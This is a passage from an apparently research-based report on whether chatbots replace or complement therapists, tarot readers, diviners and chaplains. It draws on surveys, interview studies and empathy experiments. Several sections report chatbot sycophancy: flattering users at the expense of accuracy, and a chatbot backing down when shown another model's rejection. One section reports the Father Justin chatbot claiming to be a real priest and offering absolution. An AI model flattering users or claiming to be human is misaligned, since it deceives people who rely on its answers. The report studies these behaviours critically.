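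Barna's respondents were also uneasy. Among practising Christians, 60% disagreed with the statement, 83% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture and 72% worried about it replacing pastors or spiritual leaders. These figures don't measure whether anyone has spoken to a pastor less often. For now AI seems to be an aid to both Christians and pastors. Four in ten Christians said they use it to help with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, and 41% of the 442 Protestant pastors Barna surveyed separately use it for Bible study or preparing sermons.

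People trust chatbots less than friends, family or experts on personal relationships, the subject that most clients bring to a tarot reader or a therapist. In the survey by Enock and Margetts, 90% trusted friends and family at least somewhat on relationships, 78% trusted experts, 48% online search, 38% chatbots, and 30% newspapers and television. Trust in chatbots was much higher on health (67%) and public services (71%). More Americans also think that chatbots hurt than help people who use them for stress or loneliness. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 about people who use them for stress, and 29% thought chatbots did more to hurt, against 22% who thought they did more to help. For loneliness, 39% thought they did more to hurt and 19% more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Respondents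 were judging the effects on other people, though, and many may see their own use differently.

The best available survey on tarot, Pew Research Center's *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers*, covered 9,593 adults in October 2024, before chatbots had much time to affect the market. Astrology accounts for most of the 30%. In the survey, 11% of adults consulted tarot cards at least once a year and 6% consulted fortune tellers, so many people who use the cards probably read them for themselves or look up the meanings. Across all three practices, 20% of adults took part mostly for fun and 10% mostly for helpful insights, while only 1% relied on them a lot for major decisions.

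Paying customers are therefore a small part of the headline figure, and a free app competes with a tarot reader partly as entertainment. The age pattern should worry tarot readers more. Nearly a quarter of Americans under 30 consult tarot cards at least yearly, compared with 3% of those over 65, and Pew later found almost the same decline with age in the use of chatbots for emotional support. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so they can't show that the same young adults do both, but tarot readers' most likely clients are at least in the age group that finds it most natural to ask a machine.

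### Instead of a person, or as well

Dolan reports that 92% of the English students who used chatbots for mental health support had also had some other help in the past year, and 46% had used formal health or social care services. Hannah Okechukwu, the Oxford psychiatrist who led the work, wanted to know whether chatbots replace other support or are used alongside it. These figures suggest they are mostly used alongside it, which fits the idea of a complement, a service that leaves demand for the human one intact or raises it. But the students reported everything they had used over a whole year, so a student who saw a counsellor in the autumn, dropped out and switched to ChatGPT in the spring would count among the 92%. The survey also found that 63% of the chatbot users still wanted more support.

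The reasons people give suggest unmet need. In a survey by the charity Mental Health UK, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 41% of users cited ease of access, 24% long waits for mental health services and 24% discomfort about talking to friends or family. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for mental health support, rising to almost half among those with severe psychological distress.

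HealthDay (2026) describes a Gallup and West Health survey of more than 5,500 US adults about getting physical and mental health information from AI. Among recent users, 14% had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% had not wanted to pay. The first group resembles Ana, who would otherwise have seen nobody. Some of the second group could have paid but substituted the free option. More than half of users said they turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor.

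Much of the switching may be away from friends and relatives. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a recruitment site's survey of 1,110 young job-seekers on where they first take a worry. Friends came top with 31%, followed by generative AI with 26%, family with 18%, partners with 13% and professional counsellors with 4%. If everyone who named counsellors switched to chatbots, the chatbots' share would rise only to 30%. A shift of the same size from friends to chatbots would not appear in any market record, because friends don't charge.

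The closest thing to a direct test was unplanned. In January 2026 the American company Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its free chatbot app for everyday emotional difficulties, from the UK because it was unsure how British regulators would classify the app. If Ash had been taking clients from therapists, some of those clients should have returned to them after the withdrawal. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,415 recent users, and 393 replied.

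The largest group, 27%, now relied mainly on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Almost as many, 26%, had sought no support since losing Ash. Only 8% relied mainly on a private therapist and 5% on the National Health Service. Those who moved to general-purpose AI did so mainly because it was instant (78%) and cheap (74%), and just 19% said it felt more helpful than the alternatives. Most of Ash's users were apparently more like Ana than Ben, in that they had not been on their way to a therapist.

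There are good reasons to be careful with this result. Four of the five authors worked for Slingshot AI, which benefits from the conclusion that its product was not replacing professional care. Only 5.3% of those invited responded, and they had used Ash more, with a median of 10 sessions against 2 for the rest. The survey went out one to two months after the withdrawal, and 1.8 million people were on NHS waiting lists for mental health services, so someone who asked for NHS help in January would probably still have been waiting. The 13% who were seeing professionals also includes anyone who was already doing so while using Ash, so the share who returned to professional care after the withdrawal would be lower.

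### Prices, revenue and jobs

OpenAI introduced its paid ChatGPT plan in 2023 at $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is slightly more than two average tarot readings cost in America, and about as much as one or two therapy sessions. Three-quarters of the AI users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had no paid subscription. The price gap gives people a reason to switch, but it doesn't show whether chatbots are replacing human sessions or meeting new demand. To find out, we'd need the prices of human sessions before and after chatbots arrived. In theory, those prices could fall to win back clients like Ben or rise to charge clients like Carla more.

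Insurance explains the recent accounts of two online therapy companies better than AI does. BetterHelp sells subscriptions mainly to people who pay for themselves. Its owner, Teladoc Health, reported that BetterHelp's revenue fell from about $1.13 billion in 2023 to about $1.04 billion in 2024, and it kept falling in 2025. Its rival Talkspace, which had shifted towards clients whose insurers pay, increased its revenue from about $150 million to $188 million between 2023 and 2024, although its clients had access to the same chatbots. Teladoc's managers blamed expensive advertising and customers who wanted to use their insurance, and in 2025 Teladoc bought a therapy company that accepts it. Some of BetterHelp's lost revenue could still come from clients switching to chatbots, since people who pay for themselves save the most by switching, but the accounts can't separate this from the effect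 of insurance.

Coaching seems to be growing. The International Coaching Federation estimated that about 109,000 coaches earned $4.6 billion worldwide in 2022, and its 2025 study put the figures at about 123,000 coaches and $5.3 billion. These figures don't suggest that clients are leaving, but revenue per coach rose by only about 4%, less than inflation over the period. Cheap AI coaching might be holding incomes down, but so might the arrival of 14,000 more coaches in a trade that anyone can join. The federation also relies on coaches' own reports and has an interest in the profession looking healthy.

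Product launches and closures are better evidence about regulation than about clients' choices. Woebot, the scripted therapy chatbot, closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. Slingshot AI launched Ash in America the following month. Neither event shows anyone leaving or returning to a human therapist, and any users Woebot lost to ChatGPT were switching between chatbots.

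Official US figures show that counselling jobs and pay are both rising, which suggests that chatbots have not yet taken many clients from counsellors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 450,000 jobs for mental health, behavioural and addiction counsellors in 2023 and about 484,000 in 2024. Their median pay rose from about $53,700 to $59,200 over the same year. The Bureau expected the number of these jobs to grow by 17% by 2034, and jobs for psychologists, whose median pay was about $94,300, to grow by 6%.

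Demand for counsellors may have causes other than chatbots. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying mental health counsellors directly in January 2024, and years of unmet need had left employers short of staff. Many of these counsellors treat addiction or severe illness in clinics where no one would offer ChatGPT as an alternative. The wage figures also exclude the self-employed, including the private therapists with the most out-of-pocket clients to lose. Many of those clients could switch to chatbots without the change showing in the totals.

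Clergy figures are even harder to interpret. Gallup found that the share of Americans who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from 70% in 1999 to 47% in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. If the number of clergy shrinks in the 2020s, falling membership will be enough to explain it, just as tighter hospital budgets would be enough to explain a fall in the number of chaplains.

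No official statistics track tarot readers as a separate occupation, in part because many work for themselves or alongside another job. The available records come from sellers. The Taiwanese article that advertises digital doubles to fortune tellers claims in its headline that their client base grew by more than 30%. If true, that would be new demand, since a double can answer at two in the morning and serve clients the teacher never had time for. But a promotional article would not feature a teacher whose business shrank, and a practice that invests in new software has probably also put more effort into marketing.

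### The price of a month without AI

Revenue is a bad guide to what clients gain when the substitute is free. Suppose a tarot client used to pay $109 for a reading she valued at $120, a gain of $11. She now asks a free chatbot, whose answer is worth only $60 to her, so she gains $60 while the tarot reader loses $109 in revenue. Another person, who would never have paid for a reading, gets a chatbot answer worth $15, and no one's revenue changes. Market records would show a shrinking trade even though both chatbot users are better off.

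Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure this hidden gain by asking Americans how much money they would accept to do without AI. They surveyed 1,491 AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each respondent saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange. The researchers used the answers to estimate what share of users would keep AI at each sum. The average user wanted $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. The researchers put worldwide consumer revenue from the leading chatbots at about $14 billion, so on these figures American users alone receive about twelve times as much value as the companies collect.

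The average overstates what AI is worth to the typical user, because a minority with very high valuations pulls it up. Half of users in 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11.40 or less, roughly a tenth of the price of one tarot reading. (The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.40 in one place and $2.27 in another.) The researchers capped valuations at $500, which 12% of users refused, so the total is conservative in that respect. It may be too high in others, because people generally ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and because the money was hypothetical.

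The $172 billion is also the value of everything people do with AI, not just of free counsel. Information was the most common use, at 83%, and nearly half used it for work. Only 22% used it for self-expression, the listed category closest to confiding. These users valued AI more highly than others did, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and frequency of use. So confiding probably contributes something to the $172 billion, but the paper doesn't provide enough information to estimate how much.

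Someone who depends on a nightly conversation with a chatbot, and would feel wretched without it, will demand a lot of money to give it up. The calculation counts that sum as a benefit, just as it does for someone who finds AI useful and could easily stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they make no allowance for digital addiction. The 12% who would not take $500 may include people for whom the chatbot is worth that much and others who would be better off accepting the money.

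## Interviews and field studies in divination and pastoral care

Surveys can measure how many people take their troubles to a chatbot, but they rarely record which parts of a practitioner's work the chatbot does. A tarot reader, for example, might use one to look up a single card or to produce the whole reading. Several research teams have asked tarot readers, fortune-tellers, their customers and chaplains about this, mostly in 2025. The studies are small, and many participants already had a reason to like or dislike AI, but they provide the most detailed evidence available on what practitioners will let software do.

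### What the cards can tell a chatbot

Prock and colleagues chose tarot because, unlike therapy, it has no causal link between the question and the material that the practitioner interprets. The Tower turns up first one time in 78 whether or not the querent would be happier in another job. By Bayes' rule, a querent who already thought there was a 60% chance that they should leave their job has no reason to change that figure when the Tower appears.

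The reading may still change the querent's mind, because the Tower card might remind them of something they had left out. Randomness also gives a reading authority, because nobody in the room chose the card and so the message seems to come from outside. Prock and colleagues compare this with the Kantu' of Borneo, who take omens from birds because nobody can control what a bird does.

A chatbot therefore competes with a human on more equal terms in tarot than in therapy, where it can be wrong about the client's condition. Its tarot reading can depart from tradition or fail to fit, but the cards hold no hidden fact for it to miss. However, if a user types a question and asks the chatbot to pick a card, the model generates the card's name from text that includes the question, so the question can influence the choice, which shuffling prevents. One expert in the study suspected that AI draws were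 less random than they looked. Others used a random number generator, or told ChatGPT to draw with a random function in Python code.

### Twelve tarot readers

Prock and colleagues interviewed 12 people in the United States, Canada and Mexico over Zoom, for about an hour each. All of them read tarot and used AI in their practice. Three called themselves beginners, six intermediate and three expert. The researchers struggled to recruit them because more than three-quarters of the forum moderators they asked to advertise the study never replied, and 70% of those who did reply refused, often because the study involved AI. The 12 participants are enthusiasts in a community that mostly dislikes AI.

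Four of the tarot readers let software draw the cards because it was quicker than shuffling. Some used AI to write up their readings or look up symbols. Nearly all asked it for an interpretation, but most worked out their own first. One intermediate reader, who used websites that display an AI interpretation automatically, made a point of not reading it until he had finished his own.

Three participants let AI do all the interpreting, which is the work professional readers charge for, and then applied the readings to their lives themselves. One compared connecting several cards to "doing sudoku in [her] head" and was glad to be spared the effort. Another needed half an hour to an hour to do a monthly reading alone, which added to her stress when she was busy, so she had AI turn the cards into a quick intention and some tasks for the month. The third wanted a coherent answer free of his own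 bias. Two called themselves beginners, and none was an expert.

For others, AI mainly eased self-doubt. A man who had spent more than 30 years developing his own system used AI to check whether he was overthinking. Another reader, who tended to let fear distort a reading, asked ChatGPT to point out blind spots, because otherwise it behaved like a "yes man". A third asked for three interpretations of each spread and considered them in turn, which left her with more possible meanings than she started with.

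AI can also close off those possibilities. Six of the 12 said that an instant answer got in the way of their own intuition about the cards, and the same six worried that their skill would deteriorate. Prock and colleagues say this is likely because people tend to settle on the first interpretation they see and because chatbots are prone to sycophancy, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. On this evidence, readers are more likely to keep the ambiguity that makes tarot useful if they interpret the cards themselves before asking AI for alternatives.

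The study also reports that experienced readers worried about their intuition and newer ones did not. That contrast is shaky, because the paper lists two of the three participants who handed all the interpreting to AI both among those who worried and among those who didn't.

Half of the participants said they now asked friends for less advice on interpretation because they didn't want to "pester" them. One added that friends tend to be too nice. This is the study's clearest example of AI replacing human advice, and it did not reduce any professional's income.

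### What Chinese users ask, and how they check the answers

All 12 of those participants could read cards, unlike most customers of fortune-tellers. Two Chinese studies cover people more like those customers. For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app also called RedNote. They searched for posts that combined DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that is free for most users, with *xuanxue*, an umbrella term for mystical practices that also helps users avoid censorship of "fortune telling". They then interviewed 26 users and six paid diviners. A language model sorted the comments by topic and attitude, and its coding agreed moderately to substantially with that of two people on a sample of 224.

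General readings, usually based on the date and hour of birth, were the largest topic, with 6,307 posts and comments. Love and marriage accounted for 3,411, and jobs, study and exams for 3,195. In another 1,470, players of video games that sell random prizes asked for the luckiest minute to try. People also asked about lost earphones and the afterlife of a dead dog. One interviewee would never have asked a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow. Another disliked having to pay a diviner or owe them a favour. Many of these questions probably reflect new demand, since few people would have paid anyone to answer them.

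Users tested the answers in ways that would be expensive with paid consultations. They put the same question to DeepSeek in two separate conversations and lost confidence when the replies differed. They also compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Doubao, another Chinese chatbot. One user pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected it. When the user showed DeepSeek the rejection, DeepSeek backed down. The user concluded that Gemini knew slightly more, though sycophancy would explain the result equally well.

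Two different answers to the same question are a good reason to doubt both. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because different chatbots have learned from many of the same texts and may repeat the same conventional reading. Users could properly check one step in *bazi*, a traditional Chinese system that uses fixed rules to convert the time of birth into a chart of eight characters. Unlike a tarot draw, the chart can be correct or incorrect. Commenters who knew the rules often found that DeepSeek had got it wrong, but they blamed the software and continued to trust *bazi*.

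About 71% of the posts and comments that took a side leaned towards believing the readings, but this is weak evidence of what the Chinese public thinks. People who think divination is nonsense rarely comment on posts about it, and a startling success makes a better post than a failure. In addition, about 85% of the app's users were born after 1995 and 70% are women. Li and colleagues attribute much of the belief to selective memory and the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague description as an accurate account of oneself. One interviewee thought the AI was "incredibly accurate" because of the answers it gave her boyfriend, who regularly asked it whether he had picked up a traffic ticket. One answer, that the police might have spotted him but couldn't be bothered to write a ticket, would fit any day he didn't get one.

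Some users ask an AI to repeat a reading because they disliked the first one. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 people aged 18 to 52 and followed online fortune-telling communities for three weeks in March 2025, archiving 1,842 posts and interactions. A 52-year-old businessman said that when he didn't like a reading, he made the AI tell his fortune again until he was happy with it. Two other participants recalculated until the answer felt right. Repeating a question can show that an AI's readings are unreliable, but these users stopped at the first answer they liked, so they would never notice that the readings contradicted each other.

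How seriously people took a reading depended on why they wanted it. Those who used AI for entertainment or comfort accepted its readings readily, and some let it choose a lucky food or an outfit. Participants were more cautious about major decisions. One used AI for small questions and quick results but preferred to meet a diviner for anything more personal or emotional. Another found AI good enough to replace a basic human reading. Even frequent users missed the ritual, and one complained that the answers were always hopeful and never really moved her. Only six of the 22 participants used AI for divination at least once a week, so the study is better evidence about trying AI divination than about relying on it.

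Several participants said that professional human diviners may refuse to read for people under 20 or with mental health problems, or to answer questions about life and death or other people's private affairs. One thought a conscientious fortune-teller would probably decline to advise a parent on whether to let a surgeon operate on a child, while a chatbot might offer uninformed comfort. Ling and colleagues think chatbots lack a safeguard here, though one user they quote saw the wider choice of topics as an advantage. Chatbots do sometimes refuse. A member of one community complained that ChatGPT had declined to tell a fortune and had offered encouragement about self-belief instead. The researchers didn't observe any human readings, so it is unknown how often diviners actually refuse paying customers.

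### How professional diviners answer

The diviners Li and colleagues interviewed had all had some contact with AI readings. They granted that AI handled structured information well, but said it lacked the "spiritual power" or "energy" of a gifted practitioner. One conceded that a perfected model could replace some entry-level diviners, though never a master. The belief that divination requires a person's energy is not limited to those who profit from it, since one customer interviewed also insisted on it.

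In the comments under posts about DeepSeek, fortune-tellers advertised their own services. One claimed more than 20 years in the trade and charged "only a few dozen yuan" (a few dollars). Other comments followed a script in which DeepSeek got everything wrong and an unnamed master then got everything right. In most topics, between 10% and 25% of comments offered or requested prompts (the instructions that users type into the chatbot). The share was lowest in the diviners' advertisements. Users treated divination as a technique that anyone could copy, which would leave the diviners with little to sell.

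Sellers also benefit from claiming spiritual power because customers can't verify it before or after a reading. Sixth Tone's *Can AI Change the Fate of China's Fortune-Tellers?* found that traditional fortune-tellers weren't yet worried about their future. They may be right, but those who were worried would have reason not to tell a reporter.

### Eighteen chaplains build a chatbot

Chaplains relate to the technology differently, because few of them depend on fees from the people they see. Wester and colleagues recruited 18 chaplains at universities in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, whose experience ranged from less than a year to 23 years. Each chaplain made four chatbots with GPT Builder, an OpenAI tool that turns written instructions into a customised version of ChatGPT. The first was for students in general, and the others were for three fictional students: Maya, whose sense of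 identity was changing; Leo, who was grieving; and Samira, who wanted support in her faith. The chaplains then typed in messages as a student might. The researchers interviewed them before and after, and sorted their remarks into four themes.

Under the first theme, Listening, chaplains said they mostly keep quiet at the start of a conversation, and one believed that silent company could heal by itself. The chatbots answered every message immediately. When one chaplain wrote about recently losing a mother, the chatbot replied with about 300 words.

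Connecting covered what physical presence contributes, such as facial expressions, the distance between the chairs, or the pride ribbon one chaplain wears to show students they are welcome. Another chaplain recalled how surprised students were during the pandemic to learn they could still meet in person.

The researchers used "Carrying" to mean taking in someone's worries and accepting responsibility for what follows. One chaplain thought the chatbot's advice on finding meaning was correct but could have come from a self-help book. The chaplain thought a student would rather hear it from someone who had struggled with the same question. Another said a chatbot can give any kind of information without being responsible for it.

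The least expected complaint was that the chatbots seemed eager, because they kept asking for more information and gave lists of advice that nobody had requested. Chaplains try to hold conversations that have no goal. One chaplain also noted that the system stores what people enter and can't guarantee secrecy.

Some of these faults would be easier to fix than others. A developer could make a chatbot reply more briefly and ask fewer questions, which would solve much of the problem with Wanting and some of that with Listening. Voice and video might help a little with Connecting. Carrying is much harder to provide because it requires someone who can be held responsible for the advice. The chaplains also spent only about five minutes on each chatbot, and none had built one before, so they were largely judging ChatGPT's default style.

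No students took part, and the chaplains were in effect judging a rival by the standards of their own profession. Wester and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found people rating AI as more compassionate than humans. One chaplain said that some young people who came for counselling had already talked to Snapchat's chatbot, and that it seemed to have helped some of them, but they still wanted to see a person. This is weak evidence that chatbots complement human counselling, because students who were satisfied with Snapchat's chatbot would not have booked an appointment.

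### Where 83 experts agreed

*Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* reports a Delphi study that Winiger, Smith and colleagues ran between May 2025 and January 2026. A Delphi study polls a panel of experts more than once and shows them the group's answers between rounds, to see where their opinions converge. The researchers invited 149 people, of whom 102 completed the first round and 83 the second. About 60% had a background in chaplaincy, and the rest included theologians, doctors and ethicists. The researchers counted strong agreement on a statement when at least 80% of those with an opinion agreed and the answers were close together.

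| What AI can help with now | Panellists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Administrative and routine tasks | 95% |
| Finding and giving information | 94% |
| Research on spiritual care | 84% |
| Documentation | 84% |
| Creating supportive spaces, such as peer groups | 43% |
| Talking directly with patients | 42% |
| Conducting rituals | 42% |

The panel was more divided on whether AI could replace people in any task. In the first round, 54% thought it might do so in future. In the second round, 80% did, and more than half of the returning panellists had changed their answer. Before the second round they had seen the group's scores and a selection of comments, so some may have been persuaded and others may have moved towards the majority. Almost all expected AI to be able to take over administration eventually, but only a third expected this for rituals.

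Question wording strongly affected the overall verdict. When the scale had no middle option, 75% of those who answered agreed that the benefits of AI in spiritual care outweigh the risks. When panellists could also choose "about equal" or "it depends", 46% said the benefits were greater and 14% said the risks were greater.

Respondents agreed on rules more easily than on the reasons for them. While 87% said AI must not perform sacraments and rituals, only 71% said such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate, and answers on that point were too spread out to count as consensus. Nearly all (96%) wanted to limit AI's role in moral decisions, but 41% thought those decisions belonged to religious authorities. Winiger and colleagues see this as an advantage because a profession with many faiths can adopt common rules without first agreeing on theology.

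The panel's disagreement about how to judge care matters more for patients. Nearly all panellists agreed that human presence gives care a depth AI can't replicate, but 60% also agreed that care should be judged by its benefit to the patient and not by whether the caregiver is human. At least 35 of the 83 must have accepted both statements. The two are easy to reconcile if human presence is what benefits patients, but only studying patients can settle whether it is. The panel included no patients, and three of the study's authors were on it. Most members were North American or European, and the researchers didn't measure how much each knew about AI.

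### An AI priest, an AI Jesus and the bishops

Some religious organisations have already tried what the panel advised against. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched Father Justin, a chatbot that appeared as an animated priest. It told users that it was a real priest and offered at least one of them absolution. Within days the organisation removed the clerical collar and renamed the character Justin.

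A chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, was more careful the same year. For about two months, visitors could talk to an AI Jesus on a screen in its confessional, which the organisers intended for conversation and not for the sacrament. They recorded about 900 conversations, and roughly two-thirds of the visitors who gave feedback called the encounter a spiritual experience. These visitors were curious enough to enter the booth, and few would have been choosing between the screen and a priest. Marco Schmid, the theologian responsible, said he wouldn't install it permanently because the responsibility would be too great, which is close to what the Nordic chaplains meant by Carrying.

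Austria's Catholic bishops adopted a general rule on AI in November 2026, at their autumn meeting in Salzburg. According to Catholic World Report's *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026), the rule limits AI to supporting work in worship and the sacraments, preaching and pastoral care. This is very close to the Delphi panel's preference for assistance over substitution. The rule would presumably bar a Father Justin from a parish, but a priest who prepares a sermon with ChatGPT might well count as using it for support. It binds the Church but not its members, who can still ask a chatbot for spiritual advice at home.

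### Which work each trade gives up

Practitioners in every trade let AI keep records and look things up without much regret, but they differ over interpretation. The tarot readers were willing to share it with AI, and three handed it over entirely, whereas the Chinese diviners insisted that it is a gift software can't have. The chaplains hardly mentioned interpretation, because they offer little of it. They defended silence, company and responsibility, which are the parts of the job a chatbot does worst.

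The tarot readers were reading for themselves, so an AI interpretation saved them effort and cost them no income. A professional who gives a client the same interpretation is letting AI do the work the client pays for. The Nordic chaplains don't lose a fee when a student stays at home with ChatGPT, but a university that believes a chatbot can do the job might stop employing them. They also have sincere convictions about what people need in grief, and an interview can't separate these convictions from the wish to keep a job.

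The most credible remarks are those that go against the speaker's interest. The diviner who admitted that AI could replace beginners had nothing to gain by saying so, and neither did the chaplain who thought Snapchat's chatbot had helped some students. Similarly, complaints about lost intuition are more credible from tarot readers who like AI than they would be from the moderators who refused to advertise the study.

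Interviews with a dozen people can show that a practice exists and how it works, but they give only a rough idea of how common it is. Prock and colleagues found no new themes in their twelfth and last interview, which suggests that they had covered the main ways in which people like their participants use AI. Three of the 12 (25%) let AI do all the interpreting, but even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share of readers who do so could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Small samples can also miss opinions. If one Chinese diviner in four privately thought that AI read charts as well as they did, a random sample of six would include none of them about 18% of the time, and diviners who thought so would be less likely to volunteer for an interview.

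The size of the 23,340-comment sample doesn't solve this problem, because the commenters are still enthusiasts. Most of the comments also date from the first months of 2025, when DeepSeek was new and many people were trying it out of curiosity. To find out how many customers diviners have lost, researchers would need to follow people who were already paying for readings and see who stopped. None of these studies did that, and the diviners may not know, since a client who switches to DeepSeek has no reason to tell them.

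## Experiments on why words feel personal and whether the speaker matters

A customer's recognition of themselves in a reading proves little about whether the reading works, though diviners and customers both tend to treat it as proof. The American psychologist Bertram Forer showed this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, their reading and the hopes of their ideal person. A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All 39 sketches were identical, so he used a quiz as an excuse to seat the students two places apart. He had taken most of the sketch's 13 statements from an astrology book sold at newsstands. One of the statements was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

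The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4 and five gave it less, for an average of 4.26. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted about ten of the 13. All but one agreed that they sometimes seriously doubted their decisions. The student who gave the sketch the lowest rating, a 2, accepted only five statements but still gave the questionnaire a 4 as a test of personality.

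Forer's explanation was that clients can't judge a description of themselves without knowing how well it fits everyone else. If a statement is true of 38 people in 39, a client will agree with it whether the reader has insight or is guessing. Shortly before the experiment, a nightclub handwriting analyst had claimed to Forer that clients' agreement proved the method was scientific. Forer gave nobody a genuine profile, so he couldn't show how much higher a tailored description would have scored, though an average of 4.26 leaves little room for improvement. Students haven't become much more sceptical since, according to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, which describes a 2025 study by Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin of Nantes Université.

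### What a tarot reader and a chatbot each add

Most readings are more specific than Forer's sketch, usually because the client helps. Suppose a woman asks a tarot reader whether to move in with her boyfriend. The reader turns over the Two of Swords, which conventionally stands for a hard choice, and tells her, "You keep changing your mind, and somebody's opinion weighs on you more than you admit." Both statements fit nearly anyone who would pay for a reading on that question. The woman says it's her mother. The reader then turns over the Queen of Pentacles and describes a practical older woman who worries about money. The reader ends by predicting an argument about money, news from an old friend and a short journey.

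Two months later the couple argue about the deposit. The woman tells a friend that the reader knew about her mother and predicted the argument. She has forgotten that she brought up her mother herself, that no old friend got in touch and that she didn't travel. If each of the three predictions had a 40% chance of fitting something in those two months, the chance that at least one would fit was 78%.

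Forer's students misremembered too. Three weeks after he revealed the trick, he asked 32 of them to write down the ratings they had given, and half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower rating. They were protecting their pride rather than a good story, as the tarot client is, but relying on either's recollections would be misleading. Li and colleagues add that posts about striking successes raise the expectations of the next person who tries an AI reading.

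Chatbot users usually type the personal details before the first reply. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models answered distressed Reddit posts in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They labelled each part of a reply with one of ten tactics, such as giving advice or sharing a similar experience. For each model, 95% to 100% of replies paraphrased something the poster had written, and 89% to 96% reassured the poster that their feelings were normal or valid. The models typically restated the problem, validated the feelings, then gave advice and information. One such pattern matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in one sample and 60% to 83% in another.

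If the woman types that her mother disliked her last boyfriend, a chatbot will probably reply that it makes sense to feel torn when her mother's approval matters so much. This reply wouldn't work for Forer's trick, because most other people would reject it as a description of themselves. But it is specific only because she supplied the details. She could test the chatbot's insight by leaving out something important, such as her mother's own divorce, and seeing whether the chatbot raised the possibility. Counsellors also restate what clients say, to check that they have understood. Restating is riskier in divination, because the client may take it as evidence that the cards or the chart revealed something.

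In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) saw similar reactions in 1,045 social media posts. About 61% were positive about AI fortune-telling and 6% were negative. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the Barnum effect together with confirmation bias, which is noticing whatever supports an existing belief, and motivated reasoning, which is arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. The 20 users they interviewed seldom changed a decision because of a reading, though some reported small changes in behaviour. The study had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how much of the belief was due to each bias.

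In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues had 238 participants fill in sham astrology and personality assessments, play an investment game and then read invented predictions about their own investing. Each participant saw predictions attributed to AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. Half were randomly assigned good news and half bad. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as those from personality psychology. For all three sources, they rated good news 1.19 points more valid than bad news, so whether the prediction was welcome mattered more than where it supposedly came from. The same effect would make a sycophantic chatbot's predictions seem more valid.

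People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but part of the correlation may come from participants who rate everything highly. More analytical thinkers were no more sceptical than other participants.

*AI Fortune-Teller* (Kwon, Yoo and Kang, 2026), a video work from Korea, reverses the deception. People consulted what they thought was an AI career counsellor, but the answers came from the fortune-telling of a *mudang*, a traditional shaman. Learning the truth didn't change the participants' attitude to the advice. The work is more a provocation than a controlled experiment, and people who have just praised advice on camera have a reason to stand by it.

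### Ratings when nobody knows who wrote the reply

Most experiments on empathy ask people to rate replies to someone in distress without knowing who wrote them. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* combined the results for a review led by the psychologist Desmond Ong. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effects in it favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

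AI's lead over health professionals appears larger. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared the two on real patients' questions. AI scored higher for empathy in 13, and both exceptions involved dermatologists. The 13 studies suitable for pooling gave an average difference of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale.

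The studies behind this average varied widely in their results, and the human answers were often a weak comparison. In the best-known study, from 2023, the doctors were volunteers answering strangers on Reddit. Evaluators judged 4.6% of their answers empathic, compared with 45.1% of ChatGPT's, but the doctors' answers averaged about 50 words and ChatGPT's about 210. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with an unvalidated method, usually a single question. In every study, the scores came from observers, not from the patients who had asked the questions.

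Length can't explain all of AI's advantage in empathy ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired people with a psychology background to write replies. These averaged 234 words, as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and longer than those of two other models, but readers still rated all three models as more empathic, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. Training doesn't eliminate the advantage either. University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* reports four experiments in which the human writers included professional crisis responders.

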